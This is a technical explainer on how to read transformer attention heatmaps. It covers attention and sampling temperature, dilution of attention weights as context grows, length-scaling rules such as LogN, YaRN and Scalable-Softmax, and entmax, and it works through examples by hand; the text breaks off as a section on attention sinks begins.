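# When attention patterns can be trusted: softmax temperature, sampling and effective context length

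## What an attention pattern shows and what readers infer from it

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are neural networks that process text as a sequence of small units. The components that carry information from one unit to another are called attention heads. For each text, a head produces a table of numbers called its attention pattern. Each row corresponds to one unit and shows how the head divided its weight among the units it had access to. Software usually draws the table as a heatmap, with darker cells for larger weights.

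*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, printed some examples of attention patterns and suggested, as a side benefit, that attention might make models easier to interpret. Examining these patterns has since become common. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a public viewer with more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models.

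Take this prompt:

> The shop opens at nine. The spare key is in the blue drawer. It rained all morning. Anyone who needs the spare key will find it in the

A competent model continues with "blue", and only the second sentence supports that word. Suppose one head's heatmap has a dark cell in the row of the final "the" and the column of "blue". The heatmap alone does not establish that the model wrote "blue" because it attended to the earlier "blue", though that may well be the reason.

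### Tokens, layers and heads

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, the year 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and "interpretability" becomes "interpret" and "ability". If each word and each full stop of the key prompt counts as one token, the prompt has 31 tokens, "Blue" is number 13 and the final "the" is number 31.

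The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a multi-layer perceptron, which processes information within one position, and attention, which moves information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025). Both add their results to the vector already at each position, so by the middle of the stack, the vector at position 13 can hold much more information than the word "blue".

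The attention part of a layer has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, according to a table in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026). The key prompt alone therefore produces 1,024 heatmaps, and anyone who publishes one of them has chosen it from that set.

### One row, computed by hand

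A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value vector for that position. The query of token *i* and the key of token *j* together decide how much weight *i* gives to *j*. The value vector of *j* is what *i* then receives. The attention score is the product of query and key, scaled by the square root of the key's length $d_k$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad s_{ij} = -\infty \quad \text{for } j > i$$

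The second half of the formula is the causal mask. It gives every later token a score of minus infinity and hence a weight of zero, so that a model trained to predict the next token cannot look at it. A function called the softmax turns the scores of one row into attention weights, which are positive for the visible tokens and add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\beta s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(\beta s_{il})}$$

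Here β is the inverse of the attention temperature, the factor that divides the scores inside this softmax. In the original transformer β is simply 1. The head then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

In Vaswani and colleagues' version of the mask, a token can attend to itself and to earlier tokens. The mask Xiao and Zhu print, taken literally, excludes the token itself, which would leave the first token with nothing to attend to. A heatmap should therefore show a triangle with its diagonal filled in. For the 31 tokens of the key prompt, 496 of the 961 cells can hold nonzero weight.

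As an example with invented numbers, suppose the head's input is only "nine", "blue" and the final "the", and β is 1. Queries and keys have four numbers each, so the scaling factor is 2. The query of "the" is (2, 0, 2, 0), and the keys are (1, 1, 0, 0) for "nine", (2, 0, 1, 0) for "blue" and (0, 1, 0, 1) for "the".

| Token | Query × key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
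|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nine | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.114 | (1, 0) | (0.114, 0) |
| blue | 6 | 3 | 20.086 | 0.844 | (0, 2) | (0, 1.688) |
| the | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.042 | (1, 1) | (0.042, 0.042) |

The exponentials sum to 23.804, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The last column holds the contributions, and their sum, (0.156, 1.730), is the head's result for this position. The head multiplies this result by one more learned matrix before adding it to the vector at "the".

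A heatmap shows the table's weight column but not the columns to its right, which come from different matrices. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that where a head takes information from is completely separable from what it takes and how it writes the result. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, make the same distinction. The combined value and output matrices capture what information the head takes, while the combined query and key matrices capture where it takes it from, which is all an attention pattern shows.

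### The generation loop and its two softmaxes

A language model writes one token at a time. Its input is the prefix, meaning all tokens already in the context. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an output matrix to get a next-token score for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A program draws a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats the process. A rollout is one complete text sampled this way from a given prefix.

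Suppose the draw in the key prompt yields "blue", which joins the prefix as token 32. Every head's attention pattern gains a row, and the causal mask keeps the earlier rows unchanged. The row that fed into the choice of "blue" is row 31, labelled "the", which is easy to get wrong when reading a heatmap. Row 32, labelled "blue", feeds into the choice of the next token, presumably "drawer". Someone who wants to know which tokens the model attended to when it chose a word has to read the row above that word.

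The loop contains softmaxes of two kinds. One runs inside every head and divides weight over the tokens of the prefix. The other runs once per step, after the last layer, and divides probability over the vocabulary:

$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w / T)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u / T)}$$

Here $z_w$ is the next-token score of token *w*, and T is the sampling temperature. Attention and sampling use the same function, partly for historical reasons. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) recount in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that deep learning first used the softmax mainly in the final layer of classifiers, and that researchers later used it in internal layers as attention. The temperature comes from the Boltzmann distribution in statistical mechanics and can be used in either softmax.

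A model's "temperature" nearly always means T, because T is the temperature a user can set. Typical values run from 0 to 2, and 0 in practice means always taking the most probable token, according to *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024). T can also change within a rollout. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a schedule that starts at 10 and falls to 1 over the first 20 tokens. This is another reason to report the sampling settings along with the model and the prompt, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) advises.

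The same three numbers show how the two temperatures differ. Suppose the next-token scores are 3 for "blue", 1 for "top" and 0 for "red", ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. At T = 1, "blue" has a probability of 84%. This falls to 63% at T = 2 and rises to 98% at T = 0.5. Changing T doesn't change any attention weights for the current prefix, because the model computes those weights before applying T. T can affect attention only through the sampled tokens, which become part of the next prefix.

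Setting β to 0.5 while leaving T unchanged flattens the row in the table from 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042 to 0.231, 0.629 and 0.140. This changes the head's result and may change everything computed afterwards, including the next-token scores. Readers therefore can't tell from a rollout at temperature 0 whether the heads attended sharply or diffusely.

### Three readings of a large weight

Readers commonly draw three claims from a dark cell like the one between the final "the" and "blue". The most modest, the source reading, is that the head read from the attended position. The head-output reading is that this position changed the head's output. The answer reading is that it changed the model's answer.

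In practice, people move from the first claim to the last without noticing. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, reports that researchers typically interpret the attention from one token to another as a measure of importance, which could mean any of the three. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption that attention weights indicate relational importance or information flow. In its example, a head attends from "Labradoodle" to "dog", and someone making this assumption infers that the head captures the relation between a kind and its category.

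A validity condition is something that must be true for a particular reading of an attention pattern to follow from it. Each reading has its own conditions, so the same heatmap can be good evidence for the source reading and no evidence for the answer reading.

The source reading is the easiest to justify. The plotted numbers must be the weights this head used on this exact prefix, and the row must belong to the position under discussion. The weight must also stand out from a sensible baseline. An even split over 31 tokens would give each about 0.03, so a weight of 0.84 is clearly large here. However, a large weight on the first token may only mean that the token is an attention sink, which collects weight regardless of its content.

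Even when all this holds, an attention weight refers to a position rather than a word, and the vector at that position may hold information that readers can't guess from the tokens. Luger and colleagues give an example from Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written information about Zambia into the vector at "a", where the later head read it.

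The key prompt may well contain a milder version of the same thing. Elhage and colleagues found "induction heads" in small models, which attend to whatever token followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. At the final "the", such a head could attend to "blue" because another "the" comes just before it, at position 12. The key vector for "blue", at position 13, would have to carry information about position 12, which an earlier head supplies in the models they studied. The cell under "blue" would then be dark largely because of the word before it.

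To tell how much each token contributes to a head's output, a reader also needs the value vectors. If the value vector of "nine" in the table were (20, 0), the attention row would stay the same. But the contribution of "nine" would have a length of about 2.3, against 1.7 for "blue", even though "nine" gets only about a seventh of the weight that "blue" gets. If all three tokens had the same value vector, the head's output would equal that vector however the head divided its attention, because the weights add up to 1.

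Saying that "blue" changed the head's output also requires a comparison with the output without "blue", which depends on how "blue" is removed. If its contribution is deleted and the rest is left alone, the output in the original table becomes (0.156, 0.042). If "blue" is hidden from the head before the softmax, so that the other two tokens share its weight, the output becomes (1.000, 0.269). Both methods are reasonable, so anyone making a claim about the head's output should state which one they used.

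The answer reading has to be tested with an experiment. One head's output is a single term in a long sum, and the layers above may amplify it, cancel it or not use it. Other heads may carry the same information. If someone changes the second sentence to "the green drawer" and the model continues with "green", that is good evidence that the model used the sentence, but not that it did so through the head in the picture, because the edit affects every head at once. To test whether that head contributed, one has to change its attention or output, keep the prompt fixed, and see whether the probability of "blue" changes.

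*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) studies small language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B. It first verifies that its intervention has redistributed attention, by 16 to 24%, and then tests whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Both steps are necessary. Without the first, an unchanged answer might only mean that the intervention had not shifted attention. Researchers have long disputed how far attention weights diverge from causal effects, but *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that raw weights are insufficient evidence of causal importance.

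All of this concerns one head on one prompt, but people usually want to make a broader claim about what the head does in general or about the model's effective context length, the longest context at which it still meets a stated standard on a stated task. A broader claim has to meet further conditions. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had studied for its role in tracking line width, where it attends from one line break to a previous one. Across a wide range of text, the head also attended between the two halves of a year and between the pieces of a long word. The earlier account was correct for the texts it was based on, but someone who had seen only those texts would have had no reason to suspect the other behaviors.

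## Attention temperature and the number of tokens in context

Two heatmaps can look quite different even when both heads rank the tokens in the same order and by the same margins, because the weights also depend on β, the inverse of the attention temperature, and on the number of tokens in the row. Comparing heatmaps across models or prompts therefore requires knowing both.

### One row at three temperatures

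Take a row over four tokens with scores 4, 2, 1 and 0, and compute it at three values of β.

| β | Weights | Entropy | Tokens above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.579, 0.213, 0.129, 0.078 | 1.11 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.831, 0.112, 0.041, 0.015 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.979, 0.018, 0.002, 0.000 | 0.11 | 1 |

Changing β never changes the ranking of the tokens, because the ratio of two weights is $e^{\beta(s_i - s_j)}$, which is above 1 whenever $s_i$ is the larger score. It does change the size of the ratio. The scores of the first two tokens differ by 2 points, so the first weight is 2.7 times the second at β = 0.5, 7.4 times at β = 1 and 55 times at β = 2. Any statement that relies on a cutoff changes too. With a cutoff of 0.1, the head attends to three tokens at β = 0.5, two at β = 1 and one at β = 2, although its queries and keys are the same.

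Entropy measures how evenly a row spreads its weight:

$$H = -\sum_j A_j \ln A_j$$

The entropy of an attention row is zero when one token has all the weight and ln *n* when *n* tokens have equal shares, which is 1.39 for four tokens. Raising the inverse temperature β lowers the entropy of any row whose scores are not all equal, at a rate of β times the attention-weighted variance of the scores. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) finds the same monotonic effect for ordinary temperature scaling, but gives a counterexample for sampling, where raising the temperature applied to each token can lower the entropy of the whole text.

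Sharp rows are also less stable. Suppose two tokens have scores 0.1 apart. At β = 1 the higher-scoring token has a weight of 0.525, and a small edit to the prompt that reverses the difference lowers it to 0.475. At β = 20 the same edit lowers the weight from 0.881 to 0.119. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) shows that this sensitivity can grow in proportion to the inverse of the temperature, and that it makes training at low temperatures unstable. Designers therefore can't make attention selective simply by choosing a very large β.

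### Where β comes from in real models

The oldest setting is the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. Dot products tend to be larger when vectors have more entries, and the division keeps heads of different sizes on a similar scale. Mudarisov and colleagues treat this divisor as the temperature, so a standard head with 64 entries per key has a temperature of 8 in their notation. This report includes the division in the attention score, so the same head has β = 1. Two papers can therefore report different temperatures for the same computation.

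The convention matters when recomputing attention from saved queries and keys, because a script that omits the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ multiplies β by that factor. In the three-token example with "nine", "blue" and "the", this mistake raises the weight of "blue" from 0.844 to 0.980, and the heatmap still looks plausible.

β = 1 doesn't fix how sharp a head can be, either. If training doubles every number in the query matrix, all the head's scores double, which has exactly the same effect as doubling β. Two standard models with β = 1 can therefore differ greatly in sharpness. Only the product of β and the score gaps affects the weights.

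Query-key normalisation prevents this. In its simplest version, the head rescales each query and key to length 1, so their product is the cosine of the angle between them. It then multiplies that product by a learned scale *g*. Training can no longer sharpen the head by lengthening its queries and has to change *g* instead. The scores lie between −*g* and *g*, so any two differ by at most 2*g*. With *g* = 5 and 100,000 tokens in the row, a token can get a weight of at most 0.18, which happens when it scores *g* and all the others score −*g*. With *g* = 10, the limit is above 0.999.

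Other models learn a scale without normalising the vectors. They can use one scale for a whole head or compute one for each query. In the second case, each row of the heatmap has its own β, so a dark cell in one row and a pale cell in the next may reflect different temperatures instead of different score gaps.

Soft-capping replaces a score *s* with *c* tanh(*s*/*c*), where *c* is the cap. This leaves small scores almost unchanged and compresses large ones. With a cap of 50, a score of 4 becomes 3.99, while scores of 40 and 45 become 33.2 and 35.8. The gap between the two larger scores shrinks from 5 to 2.6, and in a row with only those two tokens the top weight falls from 0.993 to 0.93. Soft-capping keeps the order of the tokens, but no single β has the same effect, because soft-capping compresses large scores more than small ones.

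A reader with access to both the scores and the weights can check the setting directly. For any two tokens in a row,

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(A_i / A_j)}{s_i - s_j}$$

If several pairs give the same value, that value is the row's β. If the value varies between pairs, the software has changed the scores in some other way, such as capping them or adding a term for position.

### Rescaling a plot and changing the model

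The first row of weights is enough to compute the others without the model. Raising each weight to the power *c* and dividing by the new total gives the row that the softmax would produce from the same scores with β multiplied by *c*. For example, squaring the weights in the table's middle row and dividing by their new total gives the bottom row.

People rescale a heatmap to bring out faint cells or make a blurred row readable. The rescaled heatmap correctly shows the weights that this head's existing scores would give at a different temperature. It doesn't show how the model would behave at that temperature, because later layers would receive different input. At β = 0.5, the head in the three-token example returns (0.371, 1.398) instead of (0.156, 1.730). If β changes throughout the model, the first layer's scores stay the same and its rows match the rescaled plot exactly. From the second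 layer on, the scores change, and the ranking of tokens by attention weight within a row may change too.

A rescaled plot still describes the model that produced the text, as long as the caption gives the power. A plot from a rerun with another β describes a model whose other parameters were trained for a different value of β. Such a rerun can be a useful experiment, but it is poor evidence about the original run.

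### What more tokens do to a fixed score gap

Now keep β at 1 and add tokens. Suppose one token's score exceeds those of *n* − 1 equal competitors by Δ. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of the competitors' score gives the leader's weight:

$$A = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}$$

For a gap of Δ = 5, the leading token's weight is about 0.60 at 100 tokens, 0.13 at 1,000 and 0.0015 at 100,000. Nakanishi (2025) uses the same gap in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* to illustrate attention fading, which others call dilution. The leading token has 148 times the weight of each other token at every length, but the other tokens' combined share grows as the context gets longer. To keep the leading token's weight at one half, Δ must equal ln(*n* − 1), which is 4.6, 6.9 and 11.5 at the three lengths.

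In the key prompt, "blue" has a weight of 0.84 among 31 tokens. If the other 30 have equal scores, its score is about 5.1 higher than theirs. If the prompt were at the end of a 1,000-token document whose extra tokens scored the same as those 30, the same gap would give "blue" a weight of 0.14. A reader would see a fainter cell, although the key for "blue" would match the query as well as before.

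Assuming that all competing tokens score equally can exaggerate the effect of a longer context. Adding 900 tokens to the 100-token row lowers the leading token's weight only from 0.60 to 0.59 if the new tokens score 10 points below it instead of 5. The leading token's weight therefore depends more on how many tokens score close to it than on the length of the text.

The formal results describe what happens as the number of tokens, *n*, grows without limit. According to Mudarisov and colleagues, if all scores stay within fixed bounds, every weight eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and this applies to any smooth normalisation that doesn't take the number of tokens into account. But if scores can range from −10 to 10, the theorem allows weights up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times the uniform share, so it places no useful limit on a row of 100,000 tokens.

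Their tests on GPT-2 are more informative about real heads, although the contexts are short. They fed it chapters of *War and Peace*, selected the tokens with the largest attention weights in each head, and measured how far the weighted sum of those tokens lay from the tokens left out. Once the selection reached about 6% of the context, or roughly 60 of 1,024 tokens, this distance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a random selection. The distance depends on the token vectors as well as the weights, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax.

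### Raising β as the context grows

If dilution results from a fixed β, an obvious remedy is to let β grow with *n*. Three versions of this remedy are in use, and they differ in when they apply and how fast β grows.

Qwen's LogN scaling keeps β at 1 up to the training length and then multiplies the scores by ln *n* / ln *n*<sub>train</sub>. YaRN, a method for extending the context window of an existing model, multiplies both the query and the key by 1 + 0.1 ln *r*, where *r* is the ratio of the target length to the training length. This multiplies the score by the square of that factor, so a model set up for four times its training length has β ≈ 1.30. If the software fixes *r* when it loads the model, this β applies even to a ten-token prompt.

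Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax (SSMax) sets β = *s* ln *n* in every row, where *s* is a learned number for each head and *n* is the number of tokens visible from that row. Row 10 of a heatmap has β = 2.3*s* and row 31 has β = 3.4*s*, so rows of the same plot are computed at different temperatures.

With SSMax, the highest-scoring token's weight approaches 1 as the context grows if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than a fixed threshold, 1/*s*. Its weight approaches 0 if all the scores lie within 1/*s* of each other. In Nakanishi's illustration, *s* is 0.43, so the threshold is about 2.3. With a gap of 5, the highest-scoring token's weight stays above 0.99 from 100 tokens onwards. With a gap of 2, it still declines, from 0.35 at 100 tokens to 0.17 at 100,000.

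Nakanishi arrived at the logarithm by experiment. A small model learned a separate multiplier for every context length up to 1,024, and the learned values fitted a straight line in ln *n*. Nakanishi then trained 162-million-parameter models on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 20,000. The SSMax models kept a low prediction error up to about ten times the training length, while the standard model's error rose markedly. Part of this difference may be due to a change Nakanishi made before the test to a constant in rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes the distance between tokens by rotating queries and keys. The standard model performed badly after that change even on short texts. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) provides some independent support for SSMax, which improved retrieval beyond the training length with almost all the position encodings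 tested in that paper.

Researchers disagree about how fast β should grow. In LogN and SSMax it grows as ln *n*, and in YaRN it grows as the square of ln *n* in the limit. Some researchers recommend, on theoretical grounds, the square root of ln *n*. For a model with a training length of 8,192 tokens, the table gives β relative to its value at that length. The last column gives the attention weight of a token whose score is 10 points higher than those of the other tokens, which all have equal scores. This weight is 0.73 at the training length.

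| Rule | β at 16,384 tokens | β at 32,768 | β at 262,144 | Weight at 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Square root of LogN | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| LogN | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 0.76 |
| YaRN | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.81 | 0.93 |

The multipliers differ modestly, but the exponential magnifies the differences. At four times the training length, switching only the rule raises the cell's value from 0.40 to 0.93.

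### Why the scaling laws disagree

When one token scores Δ above *n* − 1 tied tokens, its attention weight at inverse temperature β is one half if βΔ = ln(*n* − 1). The β required for a row therefore depends on how its score gaps change as the text grows.

In *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) study the case where the gaps stay fixed. In their model, the query, key and value matrices are identity matrices, and all token vectors have the same length and the same pairwise similarity ρ. Before scaling, each token therefore has a score of 1 with itself and ρ with every other token. They set β = γ ln *n* and find a sharp transition at γ = 1/(1 − ρ). The gap Δ is 1 − ρ, so this is again the condition βΔ = ln *n*.

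Below the transition, every token averages over all the others. Without the residual connection, which carries each vector forward, all tokens then point in the same direction after one layer. Above the transition, each token attends only to itself, so attention moves no information between tokens. For ρ = 0.5, the transition is at γ = 2, and the similarity of two tokens after the layer tends to 1 below the transition, 0.8 at the transition and 0.5 above it. Training signals vanish below the transition but not above it.

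The same transition appears when the similarities vary within a range, though less sharply. With a further assumption about how the similarities are distributed, Chen and colleagues find an intermediate phase where attention concentrates on a small set of relevant tokens, as it should in a useful head. They tested the predictions on artificial vectors and a single layer, not on a trained language model. They also present their result as a justification of YaRN. However, they list YaRN's growth as the square of ln *n*, which would eventually exceed the critical scale in their model. This matters little at practical lengths because of the factor 0.1 in YaRN's formula.

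The square-root law comes from treating the scores as random draws from a normal distribution. The highest of *n* such draws lies about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations above the average, so the top score's gap Δ grows from 3.0 standard deviations at 100 tokens to 4.8 at 100,000. β then only has to grow as $\sqrt{\ln n}$ for the product βΔ to grow as ln *n*. Chen and colleagues object that random scores ignore any relation between the positions of two tokens, whereas real heads often focus on a few of the preceding tokens.

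Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain all these laws with a single count that can be made on any row. First find the highest score and measure each token's gap from it. Then let *N*(*t*) be the number of tokens with a gap of at most *t*, including the leader. The leader's weight is 1/*Z*, where

$$Z = \sum_j e^{-\beta(s_{\max} - s_j)}$$

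The *N*(*t*) tokens within *t* of the top contribute at least $N(t)\,e^{-\beta t}$ to *Z*. They crowd out the leader if this product is large, which happens when β is well below ln *N*(*t*)/*t*. The critical scale of the row is the largest such value over all gaps:

$$\Lambda = \max_{t > 0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

For the scores 4, 2, 1 and 0, the gaps are 2, 3 and 4, and the counts are also 2, 3 and 4. The ratios of ln(count) to gap are 0.347, 0.366 and 0.347, so Λ, the largest of them, is 0.366. For a single leader with a gap of 5, Λ is ln *n*/5, which is 0.92 at 100 tokens, 1.38 at 1,000 and 2.30 at 100,000. A constant β of 1 is therefore above the critical value at 100 tokens but below it at 1,000 and 100,000.

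Hayase and Karakida prove that as rows get longer, the difference between the two largest weights goes to zero if β becomes negligible relative to Λ. If β/Λ grows without limit, the entropy goes to zero and all the weight goes to one token. For the second result, they use the fact that *N*(*t*) never exceeds $e^{\Lambda t}$ by definition, so the sum *Z* is at most β/(β − Λ), which approaches 1 as β/Λ grows. A scaling rule that grows as a power of ln *n* can avoid both outcomes only if its exponent equals that of Λ. The proof makes no assumption about where the scores come from, but it excludes exact ties for the highest score, since no β can separate tied tokens.

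Each of the competing laws corresponds to a different arrangement of scores. Fixed gaps give an exponent of 1, and independent normal scores give 1/2. An exponent of 2 would fit a row in which the gap between the top score and its competitors shrinks as 1/ln *n* as the text grows.

Their first experiment uses Qwen-7B-Chat, whose training length is 8,192 tokens. They raised LogN's multiplier to various powers and measured perplexity on books and scientific papers. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. The best exponent was about 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and 2 at 32,768, compared with Qwen's default of 1. At the last position, these exponents multiply the scores by 1.20 instead of 1.08 at 16,384 tokens, and by 1.33 instead of 1.15 at 32,768.

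In their second experiment, Hayase and Karakida trained GPT-124M, a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with a separate learned multiplier for each length up to 1,024, as Nakanishi had done. The best fit had an exponent of 0.4 to 0.5. Nakanishi's straight line in ln *n* included a constant term, which they left out because each head already had its own learned constant. The fitted exponent depends on such choices. On one of the two training datasets, it rose from 0.38 to 0.62 as they excluded more of the short lengths.

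They also estimated the exponent of Λ from the attention scores alone, getting about 2.3 and 1.75 for the two Qwen lengths and between 0.52 and 0.69 for GPT-124M. In every case, the estimate was on the same side of 1 as the best scaling exponent. This agreement is encouraging, but the Qwen data are limited for estimating a power law. Each estimate uses four context lengths, over which ln *n* grows by only 15 to 17%, and the scores come from nine documents. The Qwen exponent also changes between 16,384 and 32,768 tokens, which suggests that no single power describes this model well.

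The critical scale itself is more accurate as a description of individual rows. Across about 45,000 rows from Qwen-7B-Chat, setting β equal to each row's Λ gave a median top weight of 0.40 to 0.45, close to the 0.5 that the equal-competitor formula predicts. At half that β, the median was 0.15 to 0.20. Hayase and Karakida can't yet predict Λ from a model's architecture or training, so it has to be measured for each model.

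### Heads with different needs

So far, β has been a single setting for a whole model, but Λ is specific to one row of one head. A head that looks up a single fact needs to keep its attention concentrated in a long text, while a head that averages over the text needs to spread its attention over more tokens as the text grows, and a larger β makes that harder.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, found both kinds in Llama 3 8B. They measured the effective number of attended tokens, defined as

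$$E_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_j A_j^2}$$

This equals *n* for a uniform row and 1 for a row with all its weight on one token. In one head of the first layer, it was in the hundreds and grew roughly in proportion to the context length. In a head near the end of the model, it stayed between 1 and 2 at all lengths. These two heads were chosen to illustrate the contrast.

Their remedy gives each head its own learned temperature and its own rate of growth with length. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, also let every head of a 120-million-parameter model learn its own multipliers, and found that a logarithm plus a constant fitted many heads poorly. Raising ln *n* to an adjustable power improved the fit. A reader who wants the β behind a plot from such a model has to look it up for that head, and often for the specific row.

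### Attention that can give exact zeros

No choice of β allows a softmax to ignore a visible token completely, and each new token takes some weight from all the others. Vasylenko and colleagues replace the softmax with α-entmax, which subtracts a threshold τ from the scores and sets everything below it to zero:

$$A_j = \left[(\alpha - 1)\,s_j - \tau\right]_+^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

The threshold is the value that makes the weights add up to 1. As α approaches 1, the function becomes the ordinary softmax, and larger values of α produce more zeros.

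Entmax with α = 2 is easy to compute by hand. Setting β = 0.25 scales the same four scores to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. A threshold of 0.25 then gives the first two tokens weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the others exactly zero. The softmax would give 0.41, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.15. Adding 1,000 tokens with a score of 0 leaves the entmax weights unchanged but reduces the first token's softmax weight to less than 0.003.

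Entmax only has this advantage when the new tokens fall below the threshold. New tokens that score above it take weight from the others, and if the number of tokens above it grows in proportion to the text, entmax dilutes attention too. Entmax can also discard too many tokens. Vasylenko and colleagues point out that the range of normally distributed scores widens as the text grows, so a fixed temperature leaves too few tokens with any weight in long contexts. In that case β should fall with length, as one over the square root of ln *n*, whereas the softmax needs β to rise. Their full method therefore lets each head learn to raise or lower β.

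In an entmax plot, a white cell can mean a weight of exactly zero, in which case the token contributed nothing to this head's result in this row. In a softmax plot, it only means that the weight is too small to see, and many small weights can add up to a large share. For example, in the 100,000-token row with one leader at a gap of 5, the competitors look blank but together hold 99.85% of the weight. A disadvantage of entmax's exact zeros is that they don't show how far below the threshold a token was, and no rescaling can recover that.

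A reader also cannot apply entmax to the scores of a model trained with the softmax and treat the result as that model's attention, because the substitution produces a different model, as rerunning it at another β does.

### Comparing plots of different lengths

For ordinary softmax models, people have several ways to correct for length after the fact. The next table applies them to the row with one leader at Δ = 5 and β = 1.

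| Tokens | Leader's weight | Relative to uniform | Entropy / ln *n* | Effective number, $E_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 0.55 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 129 | 0.93 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 148 | 0.9995 | 82,000 |

The weight relative to uniform is the weight multiplied by *n*. It helps identify tokens that stand out in a long row, and for a single leader it approaches $e^{\Delta}$ as *n* grows, so it reflects the score gap. But a token with a high relative weight may still matter little. The leader at 100,000 tokens has 148 times the uniform share but only about 0.15% of the total weight. In a short row, even a dominant token has a low relative weight, because the relative weight cannot exceed *n*. In the 31-token key prompt, a token with a weight of 1 would have a relative weight of only 31.

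Dividing the entropy by ln *n* gives a number from 0 to 1. Vasylenko and colleagues use it to define dispersion, and prove that it approaches 1 as *n* grows for a softmax with a fixed temperature and bounded scores. The number doesn't show which tokens have the weight, and it changes with the length of the text even when the head does the same thing. A head that divides its attention evenly among the same ten tokens has a value of 0.5 in a 100-token text and 0.2 in a 100,000-token text, so someone who saw only these values would think the head had become more selective.

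In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) measured normalised entropy and accuracy in a transformer that classifies rows of a data table by attending to labelled examples. They placed one relevant example among a growing number of irrelevant ones, up to 15,000, and tested 20 fixed points near the relevant one. Without length scaling, the entropy rose and accuracy fell. A version that adjusts the temperature to both the length and the query kept the entropy low and classified every point correctly, while plain SSMax deteriorated at the largest sizes. The accuracy results make this much stronger evidence than an entropy curve alone. But they averaged the entropy over all heads and layers, which could hide a few sharp heads that largely determined the classifications.

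The effective number of attended tokens is easier to interpret because it is a count, and it stays at ten for the head that attends to ten tokens. It doesn't show where the tokens are or whether they carry useful information. If an attention sink takes 0.9 of the weight, $E_2$ can't exceed 1.24, however the head divides the rest. The head in Llama 3 8B with a value between 1 and 2 could therefore be retrieving a specific token or attending to a sink.

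The count also depends on its definition. Another common definition is $e^{H}$, the exponential of the entropy, which gives the many small weights more influence. For the 100-token row in the table, $e^{H}$ is 12 and $E_2$ is 2.8, so anyone reporting an effective number should include the formula.

None of these corrections is needed to compare two tokens. Their score gap is the logarithm of the ratio of their weights, divided by β, and doesn't depend on the number of other tokens. In the table's row, the gap is 5 at every length. The gap doesn't show what share of attention either token receives, so it can support a claim that the head gives one token more weight than another, but not a claim about how much the head relied on that token.

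## Attention sinks, sink logits and output gates

A head that puts nearly all its weight on one token may be looking up a fact or doing nothing. In language models, an idle head usually puts that weight on the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. Taken literally, heatmaps of these weights would mean that nearly every head mainly uses information from the first token.

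### Why an idle head attends to the first token

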